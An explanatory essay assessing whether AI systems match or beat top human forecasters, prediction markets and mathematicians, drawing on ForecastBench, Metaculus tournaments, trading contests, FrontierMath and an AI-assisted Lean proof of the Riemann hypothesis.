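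ForecastBench adjusts its scores for the difficulty of the questions. The simplest adjustment of this kind compares two sets of questions using a forecaster who answered both. Suppose an old AI model scored 0.15 on the 2024 questions and 0.12 on the 2026 ones. If its ability stayed the same, the later questions were easier by about 0.03, so the evaluator adds 0.03 to the score of any system that answered only those. But the model's training data ends at a fixed date, and its forecasts tend to get worse as that date recedes. If the model had become a worse forecaster by 2026 and still scored 0.12, the later questions were easier by more than 0.03, and the adjustment is too small, which makes the new systems look better than they are. ForecastBench would have to guard against errors like this. The institute accepts that its extrapolation "grows less reliable over time".

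Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas its own superforecasters discuss questions and revise their answers. It cites a randomised trial by the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. ForecastBench's human baseline is therefore a nominal group, and an interacting group of the same people might have done better, though nobody knows by how much on these questions.

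Human forecasters also have better tools now. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, in an experiment with 991 people, forecasters who had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo were 24% to 28% more accurate. Most current models are much stronger than GPT-4 Turbo. A 2024 baseline is useful for measuring AI progress since then, but superforecasters using 2026 AI systems would be harder to beat.

Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Two of the institute's example "market questions" asked whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment says these are dataset questions, since forecasters can largely answer them from sports and climate databases. It also suspects that leading systems rely on the market prices available to them. Its clients ask about wars, policies and new technologies, where data are scarce,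 and a good result on ForecastBench may not carry over to those questions.

In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes several who thought this would not mean much. One pointed out that the institute tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one will eventually pass by luck. If twenty systems slightly weaker than the superforecasters each had an independent 10% chance of ranking above them, at least one would do so 88% of the time. Luck could explain one system at the top, but it poorly explains 17 entries above the superforecasters on dataset questions, even though some came from the same company and their luck may not have been independent.

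ForecastBench gives fairly good evidence that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the combined judgement of 39 superforecasters who worked mostly alone in 2024. It gives much weaker evidence about how they compare with a superforecasting team working today. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment replied that a round in the same format would merely "reset the clock".

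### Ten professionals and ten bots

Metaculus puts the same questions to people and current AI systems at about the same time, which ForecastBench has not done since 2024. In its tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters (Pros) answers some of the same questions as the AI programs (bots). In spring 2026, both groups answered the same 99 questions, such as whether a company would be on a government list by a certain date, or what petrol would cost in April. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last hour and a half without seeing what the Pros had said.

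Metaculus picked the ten bots for the team by their results on the other questions in the tournament. If it had picked the ten best of 173 bots on the shared questions, some would have been merely lucky. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the team of human Pros gave to what happened. If the bots gave 60% to an event that happened and the Pros gave 75%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8), or −22.3. Zero means the teams did equally well. The table gives the average score per question. The later figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The third column converts the average back into a ratio, showing roughly how much probability the bots typically gave to the true outcome for every 100 the Pros gave it.

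| Tournament | Bot team's score | Bots' probability per 100 from the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 89 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 91 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 84 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 82 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7 | No |

The bots made no visible progress for a year, then nearly closed the gap by the next comparison. The small improvement from spring to summer could easily be chance. In its July reply, Good Judgment said the Pros had won every Metaculus contest "by a large margin", but Metaculus had not yet published its spring results, which did not fit that description.

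The Pros' lead was not statistically significant in Q4 2024 or in spring 2026, but the Q4 2024 estimate was much less precise. The 95% confidence interval for the bots' score that quarter ran from −18.8 to 1, so the Pros might still have had a very large lead. In spring 2026 it ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which made a lead of more than about five points unlikely. Metaculus warns against calling even the spring 2026 result a tie, since 99 questions can't show that the true difference is zero.

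In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins, so the average scores were close. Simply counting the questions each side won would have given a different result. The bots were ahead on numeric questions (3.47 points) and behind on yes-or-no (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), though these samples are small.

### The same forecasters, one at a time

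Metaculus also ranked the same people and programs individually, and the humans did much better in that ranking. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In summer, four of the ten did, and Pros took six of the top ten places, even though Wilson's summer results show that ten bots together were about as good as ten Pros together (p = 0.935).

One likely reason is that each Pro could read nine colleagues' forecasts and comments before settling on a number, so the individual scores already included much of the benefit of the team. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts, and their scores improved somewhat when Metaculus combined their forecasts. In spring, the best bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. "Individual" is also a loose term for the better bots, which usually combine several forecasts, often from different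 models, before submitting one.

Larger teams of bots did worse. In spring, scores began to fall once the team had more than about ten bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which means it typically assigned the true outcome only about 89% as much probability as the Pros did. Most of the 274 were weaker than the top ten, and a median weights every member equally. Someone who tested only the full crowd of bots would have concluded that AI was still clearly behind the Pros.

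The individual rankings also depend on Metaculus's choice to rank by total score, which rewards forecasters who answer more questions. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 shared questions in spring and came fifteenth. By average score per question, it would have come fifth, ahead of six of the ten Pros. However, its margin of error was very wide, which is why Metaculus uses totals.

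### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a contest open to anyone, including AI companies. Each season, people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026 humans came first and second and an AI system from the company Preseen came third, as Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September an AI won the summer Cup, the first time any AI had won, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

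That same summer, four Pros beat every bot in Metaculus's other tournament. Both rankings compare one AI with one person, but the questions and the people were different, and the Cup's human entrants were not a hand-picked panel who shared their work. Chance could also explain much of the difference. On 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, so if those ten entrants had been equally good, an AI would have come first half the time by luck. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote before the Cup ended that such contests are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) nevertheless concludes that AI is now close to the best humans, a year after he judged that it couldn't compete with them.

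The Cup also shows how a larger comparison group can make the same result look better. In spring 2026, a fairly simple bot that Metaculus built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd among 1,130 people, in the top 3%. But most of those people answered only some of the questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of them, 33rd place was below the middle.

By November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander was writing that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Cup (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander, 2026). It seems about right that they equal top humans, and the Metaculus team results also support this. The claim that they beat top humans depends mainly on one Cup, since the institute itself did not claim that AI had overtaken superforecasters, and the Pros still had a tiny lead over the bots.

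Alexander has good reason to limit the claim to traditional questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a particular party wins the election. Experts Alexander interviewed thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on these questions in late 2026, but they were unsure how it compared with an average intelligent person. AI can also match human forecasters while making the same errors. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

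### Who counts as a superforecaster?

Hatch says Metaculus Pros are not superforecasters. Good Judgment considers people for that title only after they have answered at least 100 questions on its public site, and its superforecasters work in trained teams whose forecasts it combines. Metaculus chooses its Pros for their record on its own platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly. *AI forecasting in 2026* uses "superforecaster" more loosely, for the top forecasters on any platform, which would include the Pros.

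Good Judgment has a commercial reason to protect its trademark, but the distinction also matters for the evidence. Although the two groups share a label, the Pros may be better or worse than Good Judgment's superforecasters, and finding out would require giving both groups the same questions. Until that happens, a draw with the Pros doesn't show that an AI system can match Good Judgment's superforecasters.

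Of the two main comparisons, Metaculus has the stronger design because it tests current people and current AI systems on the same questions, but its human team doesn't hold the title of superforecaster. ForecastBench includes superforecasters, but their forecasts date from 2024 and answer different questions from the current AI systems' forecasts. Hatch has invited the leading AI companies to a contest between superforecasters and AI systems, with the same questions, start time, access to information and scoring rules for both sides. None had accepted when he wrote his reply to Alexander's first article.

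## Does matching the best forecasters mean beating the market?

A forecaster can match the best human forecasters and still score worse than a market price, because the price may be more accurate than almost anyone who trades at it. On exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, a typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. The market baseline is the score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price as their forecast.

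### What a price contains

In a simple model of such a market, the price is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by how much money each trader has. Suppose nine casual traders with $100 each think an event has a 50% chance, and a trading firm with $9,100 thinks it has an 80% chance. The price is then about 77 cents, while the typical trader's estimate is 50%. The typical trader and the price are therefore separate human baselines, and the typical trader is usually much easier to beat.

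Real markets are lopsided in a similar way. More than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the 2026 US midterms, according to an analysis reported in CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. On Kalshi, most users trade against professionals, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026). Davis-Diver (2026), in *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi*, identifies some of these professionals as hedge funds and quantitative trading firms. A Kalshi price may therefore reflect the work of whole institutions, with their staff, data and software.

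Traders can also start from the best public forecast and add to it. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compared five years of Kalshi prices for seven American cities with official forecasts. After one hour of trading, the market's error was about 10% smaller than the best single public forecast's, and it was smaller in six of the seven cities.

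Different exchanges can have different prices for the same event. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that, before the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket's price for a Trump win averaged 59.5% and Kalshi's was 2.4 points lower. Trump won, so a forecaster who gave him a 58% chance would have beaten Kalshi's average price but lost to Polymarket's.

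### Score, information and profit

"Beating the market" can mean scoring better than the market price, adding information to that price, or making money by trading. A forecaster can do one of these without doing the others.

Suppose two events both happen. The market gave them 90% and 50%, and an AI system gave them 50% and 80%. The market's Brier score is 0.13 and the AI's is 0.145, so the AI loses. But the average of the two forecasts, 70% and 65%, scores 0.106, which is better than either. In general, if a blend gives the AI a weight of w,

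Brier(blend) = w × Brier(AI) + (1 − w) × Brier(price) − w(1 − w) × D

where D is the mean squared difference between the AI's forecasts and the prices. A less accurate forecaster can therefore improve the price if it disagrees with it enough and isn't too much worse.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports both tests on a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The tests used market questions from ForecastBench and a harder set from heavily traded markets. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

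| Questions | AI system | Market price | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| 1,610 from heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |

On the first set of questions, the AI's forecasts were more accurate than the market price, and combining them with the price didn't improve them. On the second set, the AI's forecasts were less accurate than the price, but the best combination still gave them about a third of the weight. Those 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, each sampled on five dates, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,610 questions from separate markets would.

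*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reports that a language model's useful correction to an outside forecast gets smaller as more people trade in the market. Showing the model that forecast first also roughly halved what it added, probably because its answer then moved towards the forecast. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that a cautious mix of the market price and a model's forecast beat the price alone in markets where people bet on which words executives would use in earnings calls, a subject that suits language models unusually well.

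Making a profit also depends on trading costs. Suppose a $1 contract has a 52% chance of paying out, and traders can sell it at 48 cents or buy it at 52. A forecaster who says 52% is more accurate than the 50-cent midpoint but can't expect to make money, even before fees. A trader whose forecasts are worse than the price on average can still profit by betting only on the few questions where the price is clearly wrong. Profit depends on bet size as well, because a large order uses up the best offers and moves the price.

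### The copier line

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see each question's market price as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. *The copier line*, an August 2026 analysis, calculates what they would score by copying that price. It was published under the pseudonym Dominus, but it links to the code and explains how to recompute the figures.

To adjust for difficulty, ForecastBench compares each forecast with the market price on the due date. A forecaster who submitted exactly that price would have had an adjusted Brier score of 0.0769 in August 2026, or 72.26 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better. Forecasters saw a price from ten days earlier, and its Brier score was worse by about 0.0076. Copying that older price would give 0.0845, or 70.93 on the index, which Dominus calls the copier line.

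| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price shown | 70.93 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the benchmark's own models scored little better than always answering 50%. They scored much better when they saw the price, but would have done better still by submitting it unchanged. If the price were the true probability, moving it by about 13 percentage points in random directions would worsen their scores as much as their changes did.

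Dominus then tested each of 527 entries against the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. Without the correction, two entries looked significantly better, Cassi's system and the superforecaster median. Luck alone would produce about two such results, because an entry exactly as good as the market has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better, and about 90 entries were close enough to the market for that to happen by chance.

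Cassi's Brier score was better than the market's by 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), and the superforecasters' score was better than the market's by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354). Dominus argues that these two results can be interpreted without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That seems right for the superforecasters, whom the Forecasting Research Institute recruited before anyone had scored them. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for its high rank on the same benchmark, and luck may have contributed to that rank.

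Dominus describes the figure of 442 as a comparison with the price forecasters were shown, but the adjusted scores in the test use the more accurate price from the due date. Someone who copied the older price perfectly would score worse than the newer one and could fail the test. On the public leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries (75%) were level with or below the copier line itself. The correction was also too coarse to confirm a single winner among 527 tests, which would need a p-value below 0.0001. The 2,000 random resamples Dominus used can't give one below 0.0005.

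Dominus lists further limits. The copier line changes with the pool of questions. About half the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room to improve on them. The superforecasters' result is based on 57 resolved questions, while AI entries answered up to 3,076 different ones. A forecast close to the price doesn't prove that the forecaster copied it, since a good independent forecaster would often arrive at a similar number. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

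There seems to be no published reply to the analysis. The institute had already disclosed most of the effects the analysis describes, and Dominus objects mainly to how other people use the scores.

### How much do models add?

Subtracting the price's score from each forecaster's score can't show who adds the most information. If the price scores 0.07 and two models score 0.10 and 0.12, the models are 0.03 and 0.05 worse than the price, and their order is unchanged. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting developer Vaticinus, makes this point and measures the added information directly. It fits one statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that uses both the price and the forecast, then calculates how much adding the forecast improves the average log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability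 given to what happened).

Adding any variable, even a random one, slightly improves such a fit. With N questions, a useless forecast is expected to improve it by 1/(2N), or 0.01 for 50 questions, so Vaticinus subtracts that amount. After this correction, the standard models in ForecastBench added about 0.001 over 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026, with no sign that newer models added more. Superforecasters added about 0.09 in the one round where their forecasts are public. If the market price gives the true outcome a 50% chance, a gain of 0.001 is like raising that to 50.05%, and a gain of 0.09 is like raising it to 54.7%.

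The human figure comes from 23 people and 56 questions. When Vaticinus scored both groups on the same questions, the superforecasters led by 0.087, but the 95% interval ran from 0.004 to 0.177. Systems from outside teams, which often search the web and combine several models, added about 0.004, almost all of it in a single round. Alur and colleagues' blend suggests that a well-built system can add more than the standard models.

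A system can also match a market by copying its prices. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market. According to its explanation for one forecast, the system relied heavily on trackers of market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market on these decisions and were certain of a cut in September 2025, when the market-implied probability was in the low 90s. Raising a forecast from 92% to 100% for an event that happens improves the Brier score on that question by only 0.0064, so one such forecast is little evidence of skill.

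### Profits and losses

The most dramatic profit claims come from company founders. One told Scott Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but he gives no trading records.

If every bet were fair, no strategy could give someone more than about a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for such a gain by any one trader chosen beforehand. But people hear about founders because they succeeded, and rarely hear about the many traders who lost their $35. The Kalshi claim has some outside support, because Preseen, the company behind it, also did well in public forecasting contests.

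Even if the story is true, it doesn't show that the AI's forecasts are better than prices in general. An AI can check hundreds of markets a week and bet only where it finds a mistake. When Alexander asked the founder whether he could do it again, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and similar AIs were now competing for the rest.

Public trading tests avoid this selection of winners because the organisers name the entrants beforehand. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, and later had them trade on Polymarket. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports the results of Alpha Arena, a 2025 cryptocurrency trading contest. In the test described in HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, ten AI agents traded currencies under identical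 conditions.

| Test | Length | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency | Ended 3 November 2025 | +22.3% (Qwen3 MAX) | −58.7% (GPT-5) |
| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | 57 days | −16.0% (GLM-4.7) | −30.8% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Prediction Arena, Polymarket | 4 weeks | 0% (Grok 4.1 Fast, no trades) | −2.7% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Hong Kong University, currencies | 6 weeks | +9.9% (Qwen) | −15.1% (DeepSeek) |

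On Kalshi, a model that never traded would have beaten all six, and on Polymarket the model that made no trades came first. The share of bets won is also a poor guide to profit. One Grok model won 71.4% of its settled bets on Polymarket and still lost 1.85% of its money. Someone who pays 80 cents for each $1 contract and wins 71.4% of the time loses an average of 8.6 cents per contract, before costs.

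These tests are short, and chance probably explains much of the ranking. DeepSeek, for example, came second in Alpha Arena but last in the currency test. The models had simple tools, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Prediction Arena had no human control group trading under the same rules. Many ordinary users of these exchanges lose money too, so losing money doesn't show that the models trade worse than a typical person.

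### Thirty years of simulated stock picking

Ed deHaan of Stanford and three colleagues ran a much longer comparison. They trained an "AI analyst" on 170 public variables from 1980 to 1990, then let it adjust the portfolios of about 3,300 US mutual funds every quarter from 1990 to 2020. Walsh (2025), in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*, reports that the AI beat 93% of the managers. The managers had earned an average of $2.8 million a quarter above their benchmarks, and the AI's changes added $17.1 million.

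The study simulated the AI's trades at past prices, so nobody could react to them. In a real market, its buying would have pushed up the prices of the shares it bought, and rivals would have copied a successful method. The AI also used modern techniques and cheap computing, while the managers it was compared with had neither in 1990. DeHaan calls the study a thought experiment about how much profit fund managers missed (McKenna, 2025, *This Stanford professor built a 'Terminator' AI fund manager*). Much of the improvement came from replacing weak holdings with index funds, and when the AI chose whole portfolios, it put an average of 42% of the money into such funds. The study therefore shows that the managers could have earned more from public information, but it can't show what the AI would earn today.

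Results from real funds suggest that competition erodes the advantage. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises a study of nearly 8,000 US hedge funds. Before 2017, funds that used AI to predict prices earned about half a percentage point a month more than other funds. Afterwards they had no statistically significant advantage, and the early adopters lost their lead too.

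### AI traders inside the price

If AI systems trade in a market, its price is no longer a purely human baseline. Suppose human traders think an event has a 60% chance, AI traders think it has an 80% chance, and the event happens. The human traders' squared error is 0.16 and the AI traders' is 0.04. The table uses the same money-weighted average as before.

| AI traders' share of the money | Price | AI's lead over the price |
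|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.120 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.050 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.008 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

The AI is equally far ahead of the humans in every row, but its measured lead over the market falls to zero. If copies of one AI did all the trading, that AI could never beat the price, no matter how much better than people it was. An AI that tied with the market might then only have tied with other AIs.

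The founder who discovered rival bots on Kalshi was already trading against a price set by both people and AI systems. Kiplinger's *Stop Betting on Prediction Markets* warns ordinary bettors that their opponents may have AI. Nobody publishes what share of the money AI systems control, and many human traders consult them, so an evaluator can't simply subtract their effect. The price is still a useful baseline for testing whether a new system improves on what is freely available. To test whether the system is better than people, the evaluator needs forecasts from a group whose use of AI is known.

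### How much room is left?

AI forecasters may stop improving near the human level because nobody can predict much more. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They think most of the remaining error comes from chance, and that trained people are already close to the limit.

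The part of the Brier score that skill can't reduce depends on an event's true chance, which depends on the information available. A candidate might have a 50% chance of winning according to someone who has seen only the polls, and a 70% chance according to someone who also understands how the polls go wrong. The dispute is over how much error would remain if someone used the available evidence as well as possible.

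The researcher Daniel Reeves has also argued that forecasting skill has a low ceiling. In a 2010 study, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football and 6% on film revenues. Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues design their contests to be hard to predict, using salary caps and drafts to keep teams even. Markets in the sports data beat a constant guess of 50% by about 0.04 Brier points, while professional forecasters beat it by 0.13 on Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions.

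Alexander then estimates the ceiling by analogy with three earlier advances. He uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. The last column shows the average forecast he would expect from the best possible AI if a market of strong human forecasters was at 50% and the event then happened.

| The best possible AI leads humans by as much as... | Ceiling | AI's forecast |
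|---|---|---|
| prediction markets led simple statistical models | 56 | 54% |
| the elite forecasting team Samotsvety leads ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| chess engines lead human champions | 85 | 62% |

These are rough analogies. Alexander calls the calculations "napkin math", and Samotsvety's score is based partly on the team's own account of its record. Each estimate also assumes that AI will make an advance as large as some earlier one, which is the point in dispute. The estimates therefore illustrate what a gain would look like more than they show that one will happen. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top humans.

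His figures do allow an estimate of how large a test would have to be. The estimate here assumes that the human forecast on every question is 50%, and that the AI's probabilities are accurate and always equally far from 50%, up or down. If the AI gives the events that happen an average probability of 54%, its Brier score would be 0.23, compared with 0.25 for the humans. Detecting that difference reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% threshold) would take about 360 independent questions. At the 62% ceiling, the AI's score would be 0.19, and about 100 questions would be enough. The gap would usually be smaller on questions with more lopsided odds, so a realistic test would probably need more questions.

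A clear AI lead in such a test would be strong evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's view if the humans were a trained team with simple tools, both sides had the same information, and everyone had agreed beforehand how large a lead counts as meaningful. If AI forecasters instead matched such teams but didn't pass them, even as AI kept improving at other tasks, that would support Kapoor and Narayanan's view. In July 2026, Alexander expected some indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

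A plateau could still have another cause, such as a weakness in how developers train forecasters. Blending forecasts is one way to check. If a human team and an AI had both reached the limit on the same information, they would give the same probabilities, and averaging their forecasts couldn't improve either. Alur and colleagues' blend lowered the market's score from 0.111 to 0.106, so prices in those heavily traded markets had not reached the limit in 2025. The gain was small, and the prediction concerns trained teams, so testing it would require the same check on a team's forecasts.

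## Who is the human competitor in mathematics and discovery?

Chance limits how accurate any forecast can be, but someone with enough knowledge and time can score 100% on mathematics problems with known answers. The human score therefore depends mainly on who attempts the problems and for how long. On FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems, the possible human scores vary widely.

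FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped to create, and a program can check every answer. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that none of six leading models could solve more than 2% of the problems, and contrasted this with "the collective prowess of the mathematics community". That community scores close to 100% because somebody had to solve each problem before it could go into the set, although a second review of a sample found errors in about one problem in 20. But this score combines the work of dozens of specialists, each writing about subjects they knew. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers looked at some problems outside his area and said he had no idea how to solve them.

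### Eight teams at MIT

In 2025 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured a more ordinary human baseline. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject specialists met at MIT and worked in eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. The teams could search the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or ask outsiders. Epoch gave the same problems to OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading model on the benchmark.

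| | Share of the 23 problems solved | Reweighted to match the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
| o4-mini, one attempt | 22% | about 37% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% | 52% |

The model solved five problems, more than the average team's 4.4 but fewer than the strongest teams' six and the pooled score of eight.

Epoch thinks the pooled score is too generous to people, because it gives them up to eight attempts at each problem while the model had one. But the average team score is probably too harsh. The advanced problems came from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and no team had specialists in all four. A team without a topologist could barely attempt the topology problems. Pooling partly makes up for this, so Epoch put a fair human score on these 23 problems between 20% and 30%.

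Pooling the eight teams' answers also helped less than one might expect. If the teams had been independent and every problem equally hard, the nominal-group formula would give a pooled score of 1 − 0.81^8, or about 81%, which is nearly 19 of the 23 problems. The teams solved only eight. They gave about 35 correct answers between them, so four or five teams solved each of those eight problems on average. The teams evidently found the same problems hard, so a ninth team of the same kind, with the same 4.5 hours, would probably have added little.

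The AI side had the same weakness. o4-mini solved only problems that at least one team had solved, so adding its answers to the human pool would have left the score at 35%. In a preliminary test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems as o4-mini. OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it owns 300 FrontierMath questions and has the solutions to most of them. Gemini's matching result suggests that o4-mini's score didn't depend on that access, although five problems are not much evidence.

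Other conditions probably held the teams back. Five people with 4.5 hours had less than one person-hour per problem, while specialists typically need hours or days. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, and Epoch expects that extra time would help people more than the model. The teams also had a slightly different objective, since they competed for prizes of up to $1,000 under a points system that gave double credit for advanced problems and a bonus for each subject with a correct answer. A team trying to win might therefore have skipped an easy problem to work on a harder one, which would lower its share of problems solved.

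### From 23 problems to the whole benchmark

Hard, research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but 40% of the full benchmark. To adjust for this, Epoch calculated a separate score for each difficulty level and weighted the scores by the full benchmark's proportions. This produced the human range of 30% to 52%.

The human range is uncertain. Graduate-level problems make up 40% of the full benchmark, but the competition had only three, so solving one more raises a reweighted score by 13 percentage points. The same reweighting gives o4-mini 37%, but it scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch suspects that the easier competition problems were unusually easy for their level. If the reweighting inflates human scores by the same factor, the human range would be about 15% to 27%.

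Epoch had also chosen problems that needed little background or suited the participants' knowledge, because it wanted to compare reasoning. It thought AI was very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark, which covers more fields than one person could master. So the same model could be roughly level with a team of mathematicians on one selection of problems and well ahead on another.

Epoch predicted that AI would clearly exceed 30% to 50% by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, an index of its research, reports that AI models had solved 57% of FrontierMath at least once by that October. That score is pooled, so the closest human figure is the 52% estimate, not the 30% one. The five-point lead is weak evidence that AI is ahead, because the human estimate is uncertain, especially with only eight short attempts in the human pool.

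By May 2026 Epoch no longer expected to find many problems that were text-only, short, easy to grade, and solvable by human experts but not by leading models. It was advising benchmark designers to give up at least one of those four features. This is a stronger result for AI than the 2025 competition, but it concerns problems that somebody has already solved.

### When the competitor is everyone who has tried

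On an open problem, the competitor is everyone who has tried to solve it. In September 2026 Epoch announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Humans score zero on this set only because it leaves out every Erdős problem that people have solved.

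Solving an open problem is not superhuman in itself. A doctoral student who proves a new theorem has also done something nobody else had managed, perhaps because only two people had tried. An open problem is a stronger human baseline when people have put more effort into solving it and failed.

Suppose each year of work by one expert has the same small chance r of solving a problem, and N expert-years have all failed. If r were above 3/N, the chance that someone would have solved the problem by now would be at least 95% (because 1 − e^−3 is about 95%), so it is hard to believe that r is that high. After ten expert-years of failure, r could still be 30%, and the next good student might well succeed, but after 10,000, r is at most about 0.03%.

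Nobody has a reliable record of N for most problems, since mathematicians rarely publish their failures. The chance also changes over time. People working on a problem in 1900 lacked most of the tools available in 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of what their successors could do. Even so, a famous problem that generations of specialists have failed to solve is a far stronger baseline than a neglected one, yet each adds one to a simple count of solved problems.

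### The Riemann hypothesis

Few problems have received as much effort as the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It gives the tightest possible limit on how far the count of prime numbers strays from a smooth formula. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis, which extends the statement to a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

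The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that separately written proof checkers had also accepted the full proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed both hypotheses with his own run.

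One mathematician and an AI system produced a correct proof, which the whole profession had failed to do in 167 years. It is much harder to say how far Claude alone outperforms mathematicians, because the result depended on several human contributions.

Alpöge's guidance was one of them. He has said that he had been preparing for the problem since he was a student, and that he steered the work to the right setting before Claude far outpaced him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Konstantin Kakaes, writing in *Quanta Magazine*, contrasted Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) thinks Alpöge may be the most skilled person in the world at getting new theorems out of AI. Persiflage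 can't tell how much of this comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing, but assumes both contribute.

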